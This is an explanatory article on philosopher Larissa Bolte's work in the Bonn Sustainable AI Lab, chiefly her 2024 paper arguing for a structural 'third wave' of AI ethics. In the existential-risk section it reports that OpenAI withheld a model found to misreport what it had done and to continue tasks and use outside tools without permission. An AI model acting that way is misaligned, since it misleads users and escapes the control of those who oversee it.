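In April 2023 Bolte represented philosophy on an online panel, *Exposing AI as a World Object through Interdisciplinarity*, alongside Vandemeulebroucke on healthcare, Falk on environmental science and the political scientist Şebnem Yardımcı Geyikçi. They discussed how an AI system's local effects relate to its global ones, and what "sustainability" means for different communities and at different scales. These differences are a problem for any single framework of the kind Bolte planned, because a system may help to sustain a hospital in one country while its hardware damages a town in another.

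Feenberg, whose account of technology underlies the 2022 paper, came to Bonn that June. The Bonn Sustainable AI Lab announced on its *News* page a public lecture on 15 June and a workshop the next day for researchers at the university, with priority for doctoral students. Bolte handled registration. In July she gave a short talk and presented a poster at FOIS under the title "Artefacts or Systems?".

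Bolte's talk at the University of Bremen belongs to the project's second phase. EASE's announcement, *Invited Talk by Larissa Bolte on AI Ethics*, gives the date as 1 December without a year. She offered a "general-purpose introduction" to AI ethics, which ranges from existential threats and machine consciousness to surveillance and sustainability. She sorted the field into three approaches rather than reading out a list of issues. The approaches differ in their topics and in their principles about which ethical issues matter and from which perspective one can see them properly. She had planned this kind of map of the field in the extended abstract.

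The lab held its third large conference in Bonn from 16 to 18 September 2025. In the call for abstracts, the organisers described "Sustainable AI" as a fuzzy concept and asked what needs to be sustained when people develop and use AI, according to the Institute for Science and Ethics' *Sustainable AI Conference 2025* (2025). Four years after the lab opened, its members still regarded Bolte's central question as unsettled. In a keynote, the media scholar Benedetta Brevini proposed asking what kind of society AI can sustain instead of how AI can become more sustainable. Bolte and her colleagues had argued similarly in 2022 that what matters is whether AI helps to maintain other systems.

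Bolte also took part in a panel with six other members of the lab. The Institute for Science and Ethics reports that they discussed environmental impacts, social and economic justice, and how to divide responsibility between research, politics and industry. Its summary does not attribute views to individual speakers, so it does not show how Bolte's own position had developed.

### Present role

In April 2026 the Bonn Sustainable AI Lab's *People* page listed Bolte as a PhD candidate, about four years after she started. The other four members of the research team were Falk, Metcalf, Rosalie Waelen and José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira. Vandemeulebroucke was no longer on the team.

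Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no completed thesis, defence or new position. Bolte may still have defended recently, because German universities generally let candidates use the title of doctor only after they publish the thesis, which can take months.

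## The 2024 paper on a structural turn in AI ethics

Bolte had planned a survey of AI ethics for the second phase of her dissertation, and she took it up in a joint paper with her supervisor, van Wynsberghe. In *Sustainable AI and the third wave of AI ethics* (2025), they ask whether Sustainable AI is a new kind of AI ethics or the usual kind applied to the environment. The paper appeared online in 2024 and in the April 2025 issue of *AI and Ethics*.

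Van Wynsberghe had announced a "third wave of AI ethics" in 2021, so she and Bolte were testing her own claim. The paper discloses that she also sat on the journal's editorial board. The two applied a demanding standard, which they borrowed from the philosophers of technology Pieter Lemmens, Vincent Blok and Jochem Zwier. In 2017, the three had called for a "terrestrial turn", in which their colleagues would rethink technology and progress from the ground up, not just add an environmental point of view.

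### What makes a wave

In her 2021 article, van Wynsberghe had sorted AI ethics into three waves by topic. The first was about what AI might do oneday, for instance as a superintelligence far more capable than people. The second dealt with practical problems of machine learning, such as models whose results nobody can explain. The third was to deal with environmental damage. But a new topic could be just one more of the many that AI ethicists discuss, so Bolte and van Wynsberghe looked for a difference in approach.

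They compared the waves with a scheme by Mark Ryan and colleagues that divides the issues into short-, medium- and long-term. In that scheme, developers can expect to solve short-term issues within current technical systems. Medium-term issues arise when AI becomes part of larger social and technical systems, and long-term issues concern superintelligence and the future of humanity.

Bolte and van Wynsberghe reject the time labels because a short-term risk may have long-term effects, and people may be able to act now against a long-term risk. A data centre that opens this year adds carbon dioxide that will warm the climate for centuries, and a government worried about future AI can fund safety research today. Bolte and van Wynsberghe conclude that sorting risks by time is impossible, but their argument shows only that the labels mislead, since one could still sort risks by when the harm begins.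 Ryan and colleagues' descriptions depend more on where a problem arises than on when, so Bolte and van Wynsberghe could keep much of them and drop the labels.

They set two criteria of their own for a new wave: a change in the issues ethicists discuss and a departure, on a point of principle, from the earlier approach. The departure need not be deliberate. It is enough for ethicists to have a substantially different view of where the important problems lie.

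| Wave | Topic in van Wynsberghe's 2021 article | Approach in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| First | Superintelligence and robot uprisings | Speculation about technology that does not exist |
| Second | Unexplainable models, biased data, facial recognition | Analysis and correction of particular existing models |
| Third | Environmental impact of AI | Analysis of the systems and power relations around AI |

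Because the second criterion is lenient, two groups who never read each other's work can still count as successive waves, which makes this history hard to disprove. The waves also describe approaches better than they describe a chronology, since the dates do not always fit. Lorenz Hilty and colleagues, whom Bolte and van Wynsberghe call pioneers of the systems view, wrote about computing and energy in 2006, four years before the earliest study of algorithmic bias that the paper cites.

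### From single models to systems

The third wave is a reaction against the isolationist view that Bolte and her colleagues criticised in 2022. Bolte and van Wynsberghe call the change a structural turn. They use "structural" loosely, to mean that ethicists should examine the structures in which objects are embedded, without committing to any school of structuralism. Because they defined sustainability in 2022 as a property of complex systems, they think ethicists who look only at a model will miss much of what matters.

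Bolte and van Wynsberghe use the electric car as an example. A car charged with electricity from coal or oil may cause at least as much greenhouse gas as a conventional one. Its battery also needs lithium, which they wrongly group with the rare earths, and they describe miners working in slave-like conditions and mines that poison the surrounding water and land. The same car can therefore be part of a sustainable transport system in one country and an unsustainable one in another. They conclude that an object can be sustainable only relative to the system it belongs to.

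Design still matters, because a lighter car needs less electricity and a smaller battery wherever people drive it. Bolte and van Wynsberghe claim only that design cannot settle the question alone, and they say the same of AI. Engineers can make models more efficient or improve the cooling of data centres, but the effect on total energy use depends on how people respond.

The rebound effect can offset efficiency gains because more efficient computing is also cheaper, as Hilty and colleagues had pointed out. Suppose a chatbot answers a million queries a day at 2 watt-hours each, using 2,000 kilowatt-hours in total. Engineers then halve the energy per query, the company lowers its price, and people send three million queries a day. The total rises to 3,000 kilowatt-hours. It would have fallen only if the number of queries had less than doubled.

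How much of such growth is a rebound depends on what would have happened otherwise. If people would have sent three million queries anyway, the engineers saved 3,000 of the 6,000 kilowatt-hours the old model would have used.

The same uncertainty applies to real figures. According to Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, the energy for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Yet Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity demand rose by 37 per cent in 2025. That total covers everything Google runs, and the two figures do not prove that more efficient prompts caused the growth. But anyone who judged Google's AI by the energy of one prompt would have missed both this growth and the main source of the company's rising emissions. These grew by 18 per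 cent, largely because of the manufacture of chips and servers, while emissions from electricity fell by 3 per cent.

Kudina and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on AI's environmental impact and found that only three mentioned rebound effects. The papers contained 150 proposals for reducing the impact, of which 47 were for more efficient or fairer software and only three were for choosing not to develop a system. This supports Bolte and van Wynsberghe's view that people mostly look for solutions inside the model.

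*On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than Bolte and van Wynsberghe do. It presents sustainable AI as an efficiency project that may distract from necessary social change, and recommends very small models or just advanced statistics if society will not give up AI entirely. Bolte and van Wynsberghe are less certain about the effects of efficiency. They write that only large companies and states can currently afford to develop AI models, and that cheaper development could have both good and bad consequences.

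### Power and the preference for technical fixes

Bolte and van Wynsberghe also ask why regulators and the public favour the isolationist view if it misses so much. They call this second part of their argument a political turn and take most of their answers from other authors.

Henrik Skaug Sætra thinks that engineers and developers see problems in terms of the technologies they work with, and so treat symptoms rather than causes. Benedetta Brevini observes that large companies that have traditionally opposed climate action welcome technical solutions because these justify leaving everything else as it is. Peter Dauvergne adds that the belief that the problems are technical and manageable keeps the public from noticing that people can also use AI in ways that harm sustainability, such as finding new oil deposits.

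Bolte and van Wynsberghe cautiously conclude from this that if the isolationist view is connected with a belief in technical fixes, it may well serve powerful interests at the expense of global sustainability. The caution is justified, because a view can be convenient for powerful companies and still be correct. In 2022, Bolte and her colleagues had also given a more innocent reason for preferring the isolationist view, which is that judging a single system makes it clear who can change it. Showing that interests explain the preference would require evidence of influence, such as companies lobbying for efficiency labels and against limits on total energy use.

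According to Bolte and van Wynsberghe, second-wave ethicists expect better design to change society, whereas third-wave ethicists expect changes to society to produce better design. To reduce the chatbot's energy use, a second-wave ethicist would ask the company for a more efficient model. A third-wave ethicist might propose a limit on the total electricity that data centres in a region may use. The limit would give the company a reason to build the efficient model and prevent the rebound within that region.

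### Bias and fairness

The structural turn also extends beyond environmental questions. Bolte and van Wynsberghe show this with research on bias and fairness, where most authors have proposed computational solutions. To build fairness into software, engineers have to express it in numbers, for example as an equal share of men and women among the applicants a hiring system selects.

Sharma (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, a master's thesis at the University of Twente, gives an example of what this can leave out. Amazon trained a hiring tool on men's résumés, and the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women", as in "Women's Chess Captain". Engineers can make the tool ignore such words and add women's résumés to the data, but that doesn't explain why Amazon had so few women's résumés to begin with, or who decided what a good applicant looks like.

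Critics of the computational approach had been raising questions of this kind for years. Anna Lauren Hoffmann argued that correcting the distribution of outcomes leaves the social hierarchies behind it untouched, and even reinforces the group categories it relies on. Ruha Benjamin pointed out that a system with no information about race may still sort people by race, while its apparent neutrality makes the result look justified. Ting-an Lin and Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen concluded that responsibility extends beyond AI engineers and that fairness requires collective action. Matthew Le Bui and Safiya Umoja Noble examined the ideologies and power structures that sustain the computational view, an approach that corresponds to the political turn.

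Bolte and van Wynsberghe infer that the third wave is wider than Sustainable AI and began before it. This revises van Wynsberghe's 2021 claim, which defined the wave by its concern for the environment. Some work on Sustainable AI does not belong to the wave in the new sense, because it measures the emissions of individual models or assesses applications one at a time.

Bias research is only one example, and it favours their argument because its structural critics had explicitly attacked the computational approach. Bolte and van Wynsberghe suggest that decolonial and relational approaches to AI follow the same pattern, but say they lack the space to defend this. They do not try to measure how common structural work is. In the environmental literature, Kudina and colleagues found only a small group of papers, mostly philosophical, that explicitly treated AI as a sociotechnical system. On that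 evidence, the third wave exists but is still a minority approach.

### Existential risk

Bolte and van Wynsberghe place research on existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival, in the first wave. They say this wave focuses on "abstract and non-existent technology" and often comes with a dystopian determinism, the belief that technology is heading for disaster whatever people do. Their examples of early, influential authors are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a "singularity". Their recent example is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

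Bolte and van Wynsberghe then quote a list of objections to such warnings that Sætra and John Danaher had compiled. Critics say that the risks are speculative, that the warnings divert attention from present harms and keep society from enjoying AI's benefits, and that the people issuing the warnings want to avoid regulation or are feeding hype. Bolte and van Wynsberghe attribute these objections to others, but the joint paper also quotes van Wynsberghe's own phrase from 2021, "fanciful scenarios of robot uprisings." They themselves call the first wave speculative, but they give no reason to think that the risk is small, since they neither estimate the probability of a catastrophe nor examine Bostrom's or Vinge's arguments.

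They also do not say that such research is over. They mention that the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford has closed but warn against reading much into this, because other institutes, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, continue. In their account, the first two waves coexist.

The description "non-existent technology" no longer fits well. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *Wall Street Journal*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even where this might be unsafe. Writing about superintelligence often discusses deception and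 disobedience by machines, and OpenAI found both in a model it had already built.

A model that misreports its work is a long way from human extinction, and Vinge in 1993 and Bostrom in 2002 were writing about machines that nobody had built. Bolte and van Wynsberghe could also reply that testing a particular model for honesty is typical second-wave work. That reply is fair, but it implies that the same worry would move from the first wave to the second once someone builds the machine, so the boundary between the two would depend on time after all.

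The structural argument still holds, because it rests on the contrast between single models and systems, not on the first wave. It even applies to the OpenAI case. OpenAI tested one model, judged it by a standard of its own and withheld it. Who should set that standard and whether the company should build more capable models, as Zeff reports it expects to do, are both questions about power. Researchers can study catastrophic risk by testing models or by examining the competition between the companies that build them. The three-wave scheme obscures this choice because it ties existential risk to one approach.

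### Restatement and reception

Bolte presented the argument again on 5 February 2025 in an online talk, "Sustainable AI: A Structural Turn". In the abstract published by Illinois Tech, she refers to three "distinct and consecutive approaches" rather than "waves". She calls the structural approach "still emerging" and says that it moves AI ethics towards political philosophy "sometimes but not always". This matches the paper, where all third-wave authors look beyond the single model but only some analyse power.

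Other papers also divide AI ethics into three, but in different ways. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) describes a move from abstract principles to practical guidelines and then to tools that suit the context in which developers work. That third stage would still belong to Bolte and van Wynsberghe's second wave, because it aims at better design. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) distinguishes ethics *and* AI, ethics *in* AI and ethics *of* AI, according to how the two terms relate. It warns that critics sometimes judge one kind by the goals of another. The warning applies to some structural criticism, since an engineer who set out to make a hiring tool less biased has not failed just because society remains unequal.

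Kudina and colleagues draw on Bolte's earlier work but do not cite the 2024 paper, which appeared after their literature search. They take the ethics of desirability and the option of not building a system from the 2022 paper, and the idea of AI as part of a larger ecological and sociotechnical system from Bolte's 2023 abstract. Their criticism of the "technofix" is close to the political turn, although they reach it by reviewing the literature. They find that most philosophical papers in their sample, including the 2022 paper, offer only general directions. They want ethicists to work through the trade-offs in particular applications, but warn that focusing only on applications would hide structural problems.

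In the essay *Planetary health in the age of artificial intelligence*, Önder (2025) tries to apply the structural turn to healthcare by examining medical AI together with the institutions and ecosystems on which healthcare depends. According to the essay, Önder is a physician who helped to organise a conference at the University of Vienna and heard van Wynsberghe present the 2024 paper there. One of the essay's examples is telemedicine, which may save the emissions from patients' journeys but uses more energy for computing and may exclude people without reliable internet access.

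Research on fairness is Bolte and van Wynsberghe's main example of a field that has taken the structural turn. The essay therefore slightly misstates their position when it summarises them as saying that ethics must move beyond principles such as fairness and transparency. Önder adds more practical demands, including accountability for AI from mining to disposal and a say for clinicians and affected communities in how hospitals use it.

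Sharma uses the paper as a starting point but notes that it uses "structure" loosely, for any level of analysis beyond individual objects. For a fuller theory, Sharma draws on the political philosophers Iris Marion Young and Maeve McKeown, who study structural injustice, in which many people's ordinary actions combine to put whole groups at a disadvantage. Sharma argues that the harm from mining for AI is avoidable, because years of reporting have made it foreseeable, and that powerful companies deliberately maintain the conditions that allow AI's workers to be exploited. Sharma concludes that multinational technology companies are morally responsible because they have the most power to change the supply chain. Bolte and van Wynsberghe do not assign responsibility to particular companies.
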